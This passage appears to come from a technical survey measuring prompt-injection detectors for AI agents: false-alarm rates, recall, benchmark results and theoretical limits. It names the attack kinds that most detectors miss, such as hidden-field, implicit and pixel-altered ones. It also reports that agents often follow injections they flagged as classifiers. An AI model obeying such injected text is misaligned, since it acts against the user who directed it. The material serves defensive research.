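If each harmless screen has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the screens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 50-screen task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At a rate of 0.1% per screen, that chance falls to about 5%. Keeping it at 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per screen.

Screens within a task are usually correlated. An agent that scrolls down the kettle page takes several screenshots of mostly the same text, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. In the extreme case, all 50 screens get the same verdict and only 1% of tasks are affected. The average is still half a false alarm per task, as it would be if the screens were independent, but correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks. Retrying those tasks is also less likely to work, because the agent returns to the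 page that triggered the alarm.

Liu's replayed tasks allow a rough check of whether false alarms are independent. Prompt Guard 1, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, flagged 31.9% of 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 outputs per task. If false alarms were independent, about 74% of tasks of that length would have at least one, but only 53.6% of the tasks did. Correlation between alarms in the same task probably explains part of the gap. Differences in task length also explain some of it, because independent alarms affect fewer tasks when some tasks have more outputs than others.

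### Misses add up over attempts

A rival seller can post more than one review. Suppose the seller writes 20 variants of an injection, and the classifier has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. It has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of catching all 20, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%.

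Twenty near-copies of one sentence would get almost the same score, so the chance that any of them passes would stay close to 5%. Variants that differ more are closer to independent. An attacker who can see which attempts worked may do better than independence would predict, because they can use each result to improve the next attempt.

Very different classifiers can also have the same average miss rate of 5%. One might miss every kind of injection one time in 20, while another might always miss one of 20 kinds and catch the rest. An attacker who tries all 20 kinds against the second classifier will find the one it misses and can then use it every time.

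An injection that passes the classifier succeeds only if the agent obeys it. If 5% of injections pass and the agent obeys one in ten of those, each variant has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent variants succeeds is about 10%. This assumes that the injections that pass are as persuasive as those the classifier catches. If they tend to be less persuasive, the combined chance is lower.

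### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Developers often compare detectors by their accuracy on a balanced set, which has equal numbers of injected and harmless items. Here are two invented detectors, with the same assumption of one injected screen in 10,000:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 97% | 90% |
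| Injections caught per million screens | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms per million screens | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Harmless tasks of 50 independent screens with a false alarm | 39% | 5% |

Detector A has higher balanced accuracy, but in use it catches only 15 more attacks while raising about 9,000 more false alarms. A developer might accept that for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that compares products. Accuracy on a realistic mix of screens is also a poor guide, because a detector that never flags anything would score 99.99%.

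*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should first choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate and then compare detectors' recall at that rate. It uses targets from 1% down to 0.05%. It also criticises a common summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), because it covers every possible threshold, including those with far too many false alarms to use. AUC is the probability that a random injected item scores higher than a random harmless one. In the paper's tests, Meta's first Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than the detector InjecGuard (0.87 against 0.77) but caught fewer injections at a 1% false-positive rate (13% against 20%).

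Developers should set the threshold using harmless items that are not in the test data, or the test results will look too good. Jacob and colleagues set theirs using test data and, in hindsight, recommended against it.

Low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 items with no false alarms. Even with no false alarms on Liu's 339 outputs, the true rate could be 0.9%, which would cause at least one false alarm in more than a third of tasks with 50 independent screens. Outputs from the same task resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent items.

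### The same sentence can be harmless or an attack

So far, we have classed every screen as either injected or harmless, but whether a sentence is an injection can depend on the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only content to report if the user asked for a summary. The sender can matter too. An email asking for details of a company's planned share offering may be a normal request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from an outsider.

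The survey *SoK* (2026) defines an injection as text that an attacker constructs so that the model treats it as an authoritative instruction and violates either the system's policy or the user's intent. A classifier that receives only the text doesn't have access to the policy or the intent, so it lacks context that the definition depends on. It may also receive only part of the attack. Chang and colleagues describe attacks split between two pages, each of which can look harmless when a classifier scores it separately.

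A text-only classifier has to treat identical sentences identically. If it flags the sentence about the report, it also flags every legitimate use of that sentence, and if it passes the sentence, it passes every attack that uses it. For a whole stream of text, a standard result in statistics limits what any classifier can achieve:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) between injected and harmless text is 0 if the two are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.8, no classifier can exceed 81% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding the user's request to the input can increase TV but never reduce it, so the best possible classifier that sees the request is at least as good as the best one that sees only the text. An actual classifier can still get worse, as Liu found when he gave the user's request to Sheltron, a use its documentation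 does not describe.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, use the same distance to study how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using the internal representations of the agent's own model. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which is 10% for a TV of 0.8. They conclude that perfect separation inside the model is impossible as long as the representations overlap. They prove the overlap only for single tokens, since words like "write" occur in both kinds of text, and assume it for representations that take context into account. Even if the representations overlap, the error could be too small to matter. Their theorem excludes systems in which a separate program decides whether to allow a tool call.

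### What task-aware detection can and cannot settle

Context matters less when an injection asks for something that almost no user would want, such as sending saved passwords to a stranger. A developer can set the classifier's threshold so that it flags only text that would be hostile in nearly any task. This avoids many false alarms on ordinary instructions but misses ambiguous attacks. A task-aware detector, such as AlignSentinel or a judge that sees the user's request, can then examine the text that the classifier did not flag.

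As with the judges described earlier, the user's request is less help in judging an action when the user wants whichever kettle the reviewers recommend. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way. Its defence uses both the request and the material the agent has read to decide whether to release or block each proposed action that would change something, such as a purchase. Even so, an honest recommendation and a rival's fake one could have the same wording.

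Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) turn this problem into a proof in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have invented it. If nothing the agent can verify distinguishes the two cases, it must pay with the same probability in both. An agent that pays 90% of the time pays 90% of the forged requests and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. The two error rates add up to 100%, so changing the threshold lowers one only by raising the other by the same amount.

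This applies even to a detector with a perfect description of the user's task, because it still lacks a fact about the world, which the agent could get by asking the department head or checking an approval record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist, since that depends on what a particular agent can verify. They expect these cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

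They also tested two versions of Prompt Guard on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. The detectors were given only the emails and distinguished the two kinds about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because neither email contained the overt attack wording that these detectors are designed to detect. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of authority, but it still could not tell whether a claim was true.

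### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, which comes from computing power. Their theorem, which also appears in the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concerns filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. It makes these assumptions:

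- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.
- Harmless prompts are sufficiently varied, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.

Under these assumptions, there is a model that produces harmful output in response to a set of prompts that no such filter can reliably distinguish from harmless ones.

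The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that deployed models are like it. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on Gluch's lecture at MIT, that the proof constructs a new, malicious model along with the prompts. The proof does not show that an attacker can defeat the filter on a fixed, honestly trained model. A seller who posts a kettle review cannot replace the agent's model, so we can infer almost nothing from the theorem about how often a classifier will miss an injection in ordinary web content.

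Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also point out that an outside body imposing a filter needs it to work with any model. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast filter without access to the model's internals will do so.

The gap in computing power is realistic, since many of the encoders described earlier have fewer than 300 million parameters and protect far larger models. This gap can cause misses even when an attacker uses no cryptography. For example, Chang and colleagues note that an agent may understand a language that its detector does not. A larger classifier would narrow the gap but make checking every screen slower and more expensive.

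## Tests on recorded tool outputs and page text

The most direct way to measure a classifier's errors is to run it on a collection of recorded text, some of it containing injections, and count the misses and false alarms. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but the results depend heavily on the collection. PIGuard catches 95% of injections on one widely used set but only 2% on another, while flagging 1% of harmless items in both cases.

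### Replaying tasks without an agent

Counting false alarms requires text known to contain no injections. Liu obtained it from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles email, travel bookings, bank payments and workplace chat. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls directly, with no language model or attacker, and saved what each tool returned. The 339 outputs from 97 tasks are harmless because nobody had planted injections in the simulated accounts.

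To produce the injected outputs, Liu put one of AgentDojo's own attacks in every field an attacker could write to, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean run. Liu had first searched each output for the attack's text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long passages when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. A detector that caught that attack would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

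Liu replayed a second set of simulated tasks, τ-bench, in the same way. Its tools return customer-service records for a shop and an airline, in a different format from AgentDojo's. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added some from a third collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The last test set was BIPIA, a popular benchmark of emails, tables and coding answers with attacks inserted.

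### False alarms and blocked tasks

The table gives results for six of the fifteen detectors. The false-alarm figures are for AgentDojo at each detector's default threshold. The recall figures use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in each set. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags at least one of its harmless outputs.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Tasks blocked if alarms were independent | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
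|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 21% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (279 million parameters) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

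The column for independent alarms uses the formula from the previous section, with about 3.5 outputs per task (339 ÷ 97). For ProtectAI v2, the formula gives 1 − 0.699^3.5, or 71%. Its results are within 4 points of the measured figure for every detector here except PIGuard, which flagged about as many outputs as ProtectAI v2, but its share of blocked tasks was 9 points lower. PIGuard's false alarms seem to cluster in certain tasks, as Prompt Guard 1's did, but the evidence is modest because Liu's 95% interval for PIGuard's blocked tasks runs from 51 to 70%.

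A developer can therefore use the false-positive rate and the typical task length to estimate roughly how many tasks a detector will disrupt. This estimate assumes that a task fails if any of its outputs is flagged. No agent ran during the replay, so Liu could not observe whether one would have recovered, for example by calling the tool again.

Detectors with higher false-positive rates on one set of tool outputs also tended to have higher rates on the other. Liu found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

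### Words and formats that trigger false alarms

Researchers once attributed false alarms mainly to vocabulary. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences. The four openly available detectors they tried classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, a fault Li and Liu called over-defence.

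Li and Liu also trained a detector, now called PIGuard, to avoid flagging harmless text just because it contains certain words. They ran each entry in the detector's vocabulary through it separately, noted which ones it flagged, and added harmless sentences containing those words to its training data.

Newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used it to test several general safety filters, which look for harmful requests as well as injections. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 2.7% of those with three. Granite performed worst, flagging 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively.

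But a detector can pass this test and still raise false alarms on tool outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, even though its developers had designed it to avoid over-defence. The harmless outputs that detectors flagged were typically plain confirmations and records with no instructions in them. AgentDojo's format, a list of field names and values, seems to be part of the cause. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of harmless outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall stayed at about 74%. Labelling the text's source as a tool result instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

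Developers can make these changes with almost no effort, but the changes don't make a detector effective if it is unsuited to the data. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Recall depends on the benchmark

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two sets was 0.01. Even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the correlation was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped ranks between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

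At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Some of the harmless outputs, like the password confirmation described earlier, received the highest possible score. A threshold high enough to pass nearly all the harmless outputs also passes nearly all the injections, which is why PIGuard's score is 2.1%.

The recall figures for AgentDojo are less precise than they look because the main test counted the same harmless outputs three times. It combined three attacks, each replayed through the same 339 calls. In each replay, 144 outputs contained the attack and 195 did not, which gave 585 harmless items but only 195 distinct ones. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one distinct harmless output to be flagged, and one or two unusual outputs can determine the threshold. The Llama judge's recall was 55.3%, with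 a 95% interval of 27% to 75%, and Liu attributes the wide interval to a few harmless outputs with high scores. The ten-point gap between Horizon-Labs and Prismor may therefore not reflect a real difference, but the gap between 82% and 2% is too large for this imprecision alone to explain.

Liu also set each threshold using the same harmless items as the test, which favours the detectors, and all of the attacks were fixed templates. The recall figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on how often the detectors would catch an attacker who revises the injection. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, but they were measured on simulated tool outputs. Real tools return longer and messier text, and the effect of field names suggests that this would change the rates.

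### What the training data explains

The developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough about their training data for Liu to search it for exact copies of the test material. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, which Liu used for the main results. However, PIGuard had been trained on the same kinds of emails, tables and coding answers, with attacks inserted in the same way.

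PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in product names in τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording gave no advantage when the surrounding text was new, although with only nine attacks absent from the training data, the comparison could have missed a small advantage.

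Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, led on both sets of simulated tasks. Liu found no overlap between the test sets and the parts of its training data that contain injections, and concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The exceptions are Prismor and Prompt Guard 2, which caught about 70% of AgentDojo's injections even though their documentation doesn't mention training on tool outputs. Liu suggests, at least for Prismor, that this is because AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, like the hostile chatbot prompts in older training sets. Training data is a plausible but unproven explanation for the results, because the detectors also differ in size, design and age, and Liu's overlap check could detect only exact copies.

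Two other studies support it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of injections, other attacks and harmless prompts. When the training and test items came from the same datasets, the classifier for one 8-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

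Fomin attributes the drop to a shortcut. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without detecting an attack. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time. However, datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts showed a similar drop, so the shortcut is only part of the cause.

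In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on injected forum comments. It caught 90% of other injected comments written for the same benchmark but none of the injections in pop-ups, emails or web forms.

### Injections that most detectors miss

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, and almost every detector Liu tested missed most of the attacks that ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. Prompt Guard 1 was next with 39%, and no other approach shown caught more than 20%. These attacks may only waste the agent's time, but the results show that recall can differ widely between kinds of attack. Sheltron, for example, caught 87% of the attacks that changed the agent's answer to the user's question but only 16% of those that planted active malicious code.

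For WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious passages from five published attacks on web agents. Two people checked each passage for an explicit instruction and agreed that 601 contained one. The other 390 try to mislead the agent in other ways, such as misstating a product's price or presenting a form field as the right place to enter personal details.

PromptArmor, which here used GPT-4o as a judge, was the most accurate of the five detectors. It caught 46% of the passages with explicit instructions and none of the 390 without them. Counting a flag from any of the five detectors raised these figures only to 48% and 4%.

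Detectors also missed some explicit instructions. The combined detectors caught every explicit instruction in the web forms but only 1.4% of those in pop-ups, where auxiliary text surrounded the instruction. Prompt Guard 2, which did well on AgentDojo, caught none of the 84 injected forum comments. PromptArmor caught 61% of them (95% interval: 50 to 71%).

False alarms were rare in this test, at 0.1% for PromptArmor and 1.7% for the combination. But these rates are per passage, and a page contains several passages. For forum comments, the combination flagged 2.5% of harmless passages, and a page has 6.7 passages on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 15.5% of harmless forum pages would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent.

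The passages without instructions raise the question of what a detector should catch. If a rival seller falsely claims in a review that the kettle has been recalled, the agent may abandon the purchase. The review contains no instructions for a classifier to detect. The user is left without the kettle whether or not this counts as an injection, and a low miss rate on explicit instructions does not measure this risk.

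### Pairs of web pages from a deployed browser agent

Simulated tool outputs are tidy, and researchers wrote the attacks in the sets described so far. *BrowseSafe++* is closer to real browsing. Chen and colleagues assembled 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an injection. The pages cover twelve types of website, such as news articles, shared documents and forums. About five in six of the injections come from live websites, and the rest come from an earlier version of the benchmark. Each page exists as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector for the screenshots.

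The paper tests BrowseSafe-Guard and the sixteen prompted models on the 9,175 pairs held out from training. The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate. The paper reports accuracy and F1 rather than recall, but recall can be calculated from them because half the test pages contain injections. The recall figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because it left about 4 to 5% of pages unclassified, mostly by refusing.

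| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 96.5% / 14.3% | 96.7% / 15.1% | 96.1% / 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, standard threshold | 98.0% / 1.4% | 93.8% / 7.4% | 91.9% / 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, low-false-positive threshold | 97.2% / 0.8% | 83.5% / 0.9% | 83.5% / 1.2% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models in every view, but it flagged about one harmless page in seven. In a task with ten independent, harmless Markdown pages, it would have an 81% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The chance would be 32% for Opus 5.5. For BrowseSafe-Guard, it would be 54% at the standard threshold and 8% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold also increases BrowseSafe-Guard's miss rate on Markdown from 6% to about 16%, and its F1 is then 90.6, slightly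 below GPT-6 Astra's 91.3. Ranking by F1 would therefore favour GPT-6 Astra, even though it raises about 17 times as many false alarms and would disrupt far more tasks.

The prompted models' false alarms depend partly on the prompt Chen and colleagues used. While building the benchmark, they had Claude Sonnet 5 check the converted pages and kept a pair only if it judged the clean copy harmless in every view. With the detection prompt, the same model flagged 21 to 28% of the clean copies. They used the same published prompt for every model, so the table doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would do with a prompt written for it.

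BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of being trained on pages that went through the same selection and rewriting process as the test pages. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, co-developed both the detector and the benchmark. PIGuard had a similar advantage on BIPIA, where it caught 95% of injections. Fomin's results suggest that BrowseSafe-Guard would do worse on pages from another source. The comparison shows that a small model trained on suitable data can match or beat much larger ones on that kind of data at a fraction of the cost, but not that BrowseSafe-Guard would beat them on another company's traffic.

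The selection of injections for the benchmark affects the recall of every detector in the table. Test pages from live websites passed the same filters as the training pages. A classifier or a text pattern had to flag the page, and at least four of six votes from three commercial models had to confirm the injection. The test set therefore excludes live-website attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed. Recall here measures the share of already recognisable attacks that a detector catches, and the true share on live websites could be lower. GPT-5.5 had a more direct advantage because it was one of the three voting models as well as one of the sixteen tested.

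The benchmark's composition fits this concern. Chen and colleagues describe the wording of 96% of the injections as explicit, 3% as indirect and 1% as stealthy. Real attackers may rarely use subtle wording, but a selection process that favours obvious attacks would produce the same proportions. The WAInjectBench results suggest that detectors miss the less explicit attacks.

### One injection in three views

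Each injection in *BrowseSafe++* appears in full in every view, because Chen and colleagues discarded pairs in which conversion had lost any of the injection. Detectors still caught some injections in one view and missed them in another. On Markdown, recall dropped by 14 to 16 points for injections that assign the agent a new role, are meant to change its preferences or entice it with claims about available tools. It dropped by only 4 points for open commands to ignore previous instructions.

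A likely reason is that an open command to ignore instructions looks suspicious anywhere, while other injections are easier to recognise from their surroundings. HTML shows whether a passage is in a comment, a hidden form field or a block of user reviews. Converting the page to Markdown removes much of this information, so an injection in a hidden field can look like an ordinary paragraph. Hidden text explains only part of the drop, because about three-quarters of the injections are in ordinary paragraphs, user posts or the body of shared documents. Chen and colleagues also truncated the Markdown at 40,000 characters for the prompted models, which could have removed an injection near the end of a long page.

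At the stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 97% of injections in HTML and about 84% in Markdown, whereas GPT-6 Astra did equally well on both. If HTML simply contained more evidence, GPT-6 Astra should have done better on it too. Chen and colleagues inserted each injection into the page's HTML and then converted the page to the other formats. The insertion may have left traces in the code that BrowseSafe-Guard learned to recognize from its training pairs, and the conversion may have removed them. This is speculation, but if it's right, the HTML figures overstate how well the detector would do on real pages, which lack these traces.

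A developer can run the same detector on several views of a page and act on a flag from any of them. With GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, this raised recall from 73.7% in the best single view to 87.7% across the three text views. It also keeps every false alarm from each view. GPT-OSS flagged 35% of harmless accessibility trees, one of the three views, so the combination must flag at least 35% of harmless pages.

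In Liu's study, page format affected the ranking of detectors less than the benchmark did. The rank correlation between HTML and Markdown was 0.79, compared with 0.01 to 0.31 between the three benchmarks. A developer who can run only a few tests would therefore learn more from adding a second source of pages than from adding a second format. Each detector's threshold still has to suit the format it will run on.

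### Models that flag an injection and still follow it

Chen and colleagues also compared how a model classified a page with what it did when working on the same page. They tested fifteen models both as classifiers reading the Markdown view and as agents with a user's task and simulated tools. GPT-5.4 judged whether the agents had followed the injection. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of those (74.15%, the 74% figure mentioned earlier) the same model had flagged the page as a classifier.

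The models differed widely in how often they did both:

| Model | Share of attacked pages that the model both flagged and followed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |

The models' published accuracy and false-positive rates imply that they flagged about 78% of attacked pages on average in the Markdown view. They had flagged 74% of the injections they followed, which is almost the same rate, so a flag in one test was nearly useless for predicting resistance in the other. The comparison is rough because models that follow more injections carry more weight in the 74%.

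The test may overstate how often the models would follow injected instructions in use. The task prompt instructed the agent to carry out every step itself without pausing for confirmation. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction as a success, including an attempted tool call or a change of tone. In a separate test that counted only attacks achieving the attacker's whole goal, unrevised injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2% of tasks.

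The two tests also prompt the model differently. The classification prompt defines prompt injection and asks only about that, while an agent in the middle of a task receives no such reminder. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked for signs of recognition during the task itself. They trained probes on the internal activations of eight open models, taken after each model had read a tool output but before it began its reply. The probes predicted whether that output contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. Their AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and developer instructions that were all absent from the training data.

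The agents still followed many of the injections. In a difficult AgentDojo setting, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time against one 27-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues then inserted a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score was high, and the attack success rate fell to zero. With a smaller model, it fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. This is some evidence for using a flag to warn the agent instead of blocking the content, at least when the warning becomes part of the agent's own reasoning.

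A developer needs access to the model's internals to use this method directly, although a probe on a small open model also worked on transcripts from other agents. The AUC figures are somewhat inflated, because Dong and colleagues reported results from the layer of each model that did best on the test data. A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can also have poor recall at a low false-positive rate. PIGuard had an AUC of 0.83 on AgentDojo, but it caught 2% of the injections when Liu limited its false-positive rate to 1%.

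## Tests on recorded screenshots

Chen and colleagues also tested detectors on full-page screenshots of the *BrowseSafe++* test pages. BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector, which they trained on such pages, reached an F1 of 93.32 and flagged 6.08% of harmless pages. The best of four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 of 78.70 and flagged 28.08% of harmless pages.

They report accuracy and false-positive rates but not miss rates. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so accuracy is the average of the share of attacked pages flagged and the share of clean pages passed:

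accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false-positive rate)

Since the miss rate is one minus recall, this rearranges to:

miss rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false-positive rate

The trained detector's accuracy is 93.36%, so its miss rate is 2 × 6.64 − 6.08 = 7.2%. The same step gives the other miss rates:

| Detector | F1 | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot detector | 93.32 | 93.36% | 6.08% | 7% |
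| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompted | 78.70 | 77.55% | 28.08% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 64.81 | 65.24% | 33.83% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, prompted | 37.53 | 59.15% | 6.72% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, prompted | 34.46 | 55.51% | 12.47% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 nano raises about as many false alarms as the trained detector but misses ten times as many injections. Flash-Lite catches most injections, but in a task with ten independent harmless pages it would have a 96% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Even the trained detector would have a 47% chance. A stricter threshold would lower that chance, but Chen and colleagues give the detector's results at only one threshold. Its AUC of 0.98 doesn't determine how many injections it would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

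The trained detector's error rates on screenshots are close to those of the text detector, which misses 8% of injections and flags 6% of harmless pages on accessibility trees. Some prompted models did much worse on screenshots than on accessibility trees. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of injections in accessibility trees, with a false-positive rate of 39%, but only 25% of injections in screenshots.

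This comparison is weak evidence about the best current models, because all four prompted models are small or older ones. Chen and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on images, and both did better than Flash-Lite on text. The prompted models were also given the prompt written for HTML, which told them to look for attacks in comments and hidden form fields that a screenshot doesn't show. As with text, the trained detector had the advantage of learning from pages prepared the same way as the test pages.

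### Visible attacks and near-invisible ones

*BrowseSafe++* contains only text injections. *WAInjectBench* also covers altered pixels, with 2,022 malicious images from six published attacks and 948 harmless ones. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on a similar collection based on that benchmark. Both teams also prompted GPT-4o as a judge, so it appears twice in the table. The top seven rows give recall, and the last two give false-positive rates.

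| Images | What the attacker changes | GPT-4o, run by Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, run by Du and colleagues | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | Adds pop-ups, emails or messages | 94% | 89% and 93% | 82% and 81% |
| WASP | Adds forum posts or issue reports | 93% | 92% | 71% |
| EIA | Adds faint form elements | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-up | Adds pop-up windows | 75% | 84% | 70% |
| WebInject | Slightly alters pixels across the page | 0% | 0% | 53% |
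| VWA-Adv, picture alone | Slightly alters a product picture | 3% | 4% | 75% |
| VWA-Adv, whole screenshot | The same, seen as part of the page | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Harmless pictures | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless screenshots | Nothing | 0.3% | 0% | 14% |

Du and colleagues split the VPI-Bench images into attacks on browser agents and attacks on computer-use agents, which is why that row has two figures.

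GPT-4o caught at least three-quarters of the attacks that add something visible to the page, but almost none that only alter pixels. Combining all five of Liu and colleagues' image detectors raised recall on the altered pixels to between 12 and 29%, but also flagged 17% of harmless screenshots. Requiring a majority of the five to agree removed every false alarm, but average recall was 1%.

The detectors trained on images did badly even on visible attacks. One of them, a classifier built on a standard image encoder, caught none of the pop-ups or forum posts. Its harmless training examples were general photographs, and its malicious ones came from a collection built for other attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained it on one of the web attacks instead, it detected that attack better, but it either detected other attacks poorly or raised many false alarms. For example, it flagged 20% of harmless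 screenshots after training on screenshots with altered product pictures. BrowseSafe-Guard's much better results on its own benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle kinds of attack that weren't in its training data.

An altered picture can become easier to detect once a model has captioned it. VWA-Adv attacks agents that receive a caption with each picture by altering the picture so that the captioning model writes something the attacker wants. Of the 298 captions, 94 contained an explicit instruction, and the text detector PromptArmor caught 40% of those. GPT-4o caught 3% of the altered pictures. Scanning the captions as well as the pictures can therefore help protect an agent that uses captions, but it doesn't help with an agent that takes in the pixels directly.

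### Two averages for the same model

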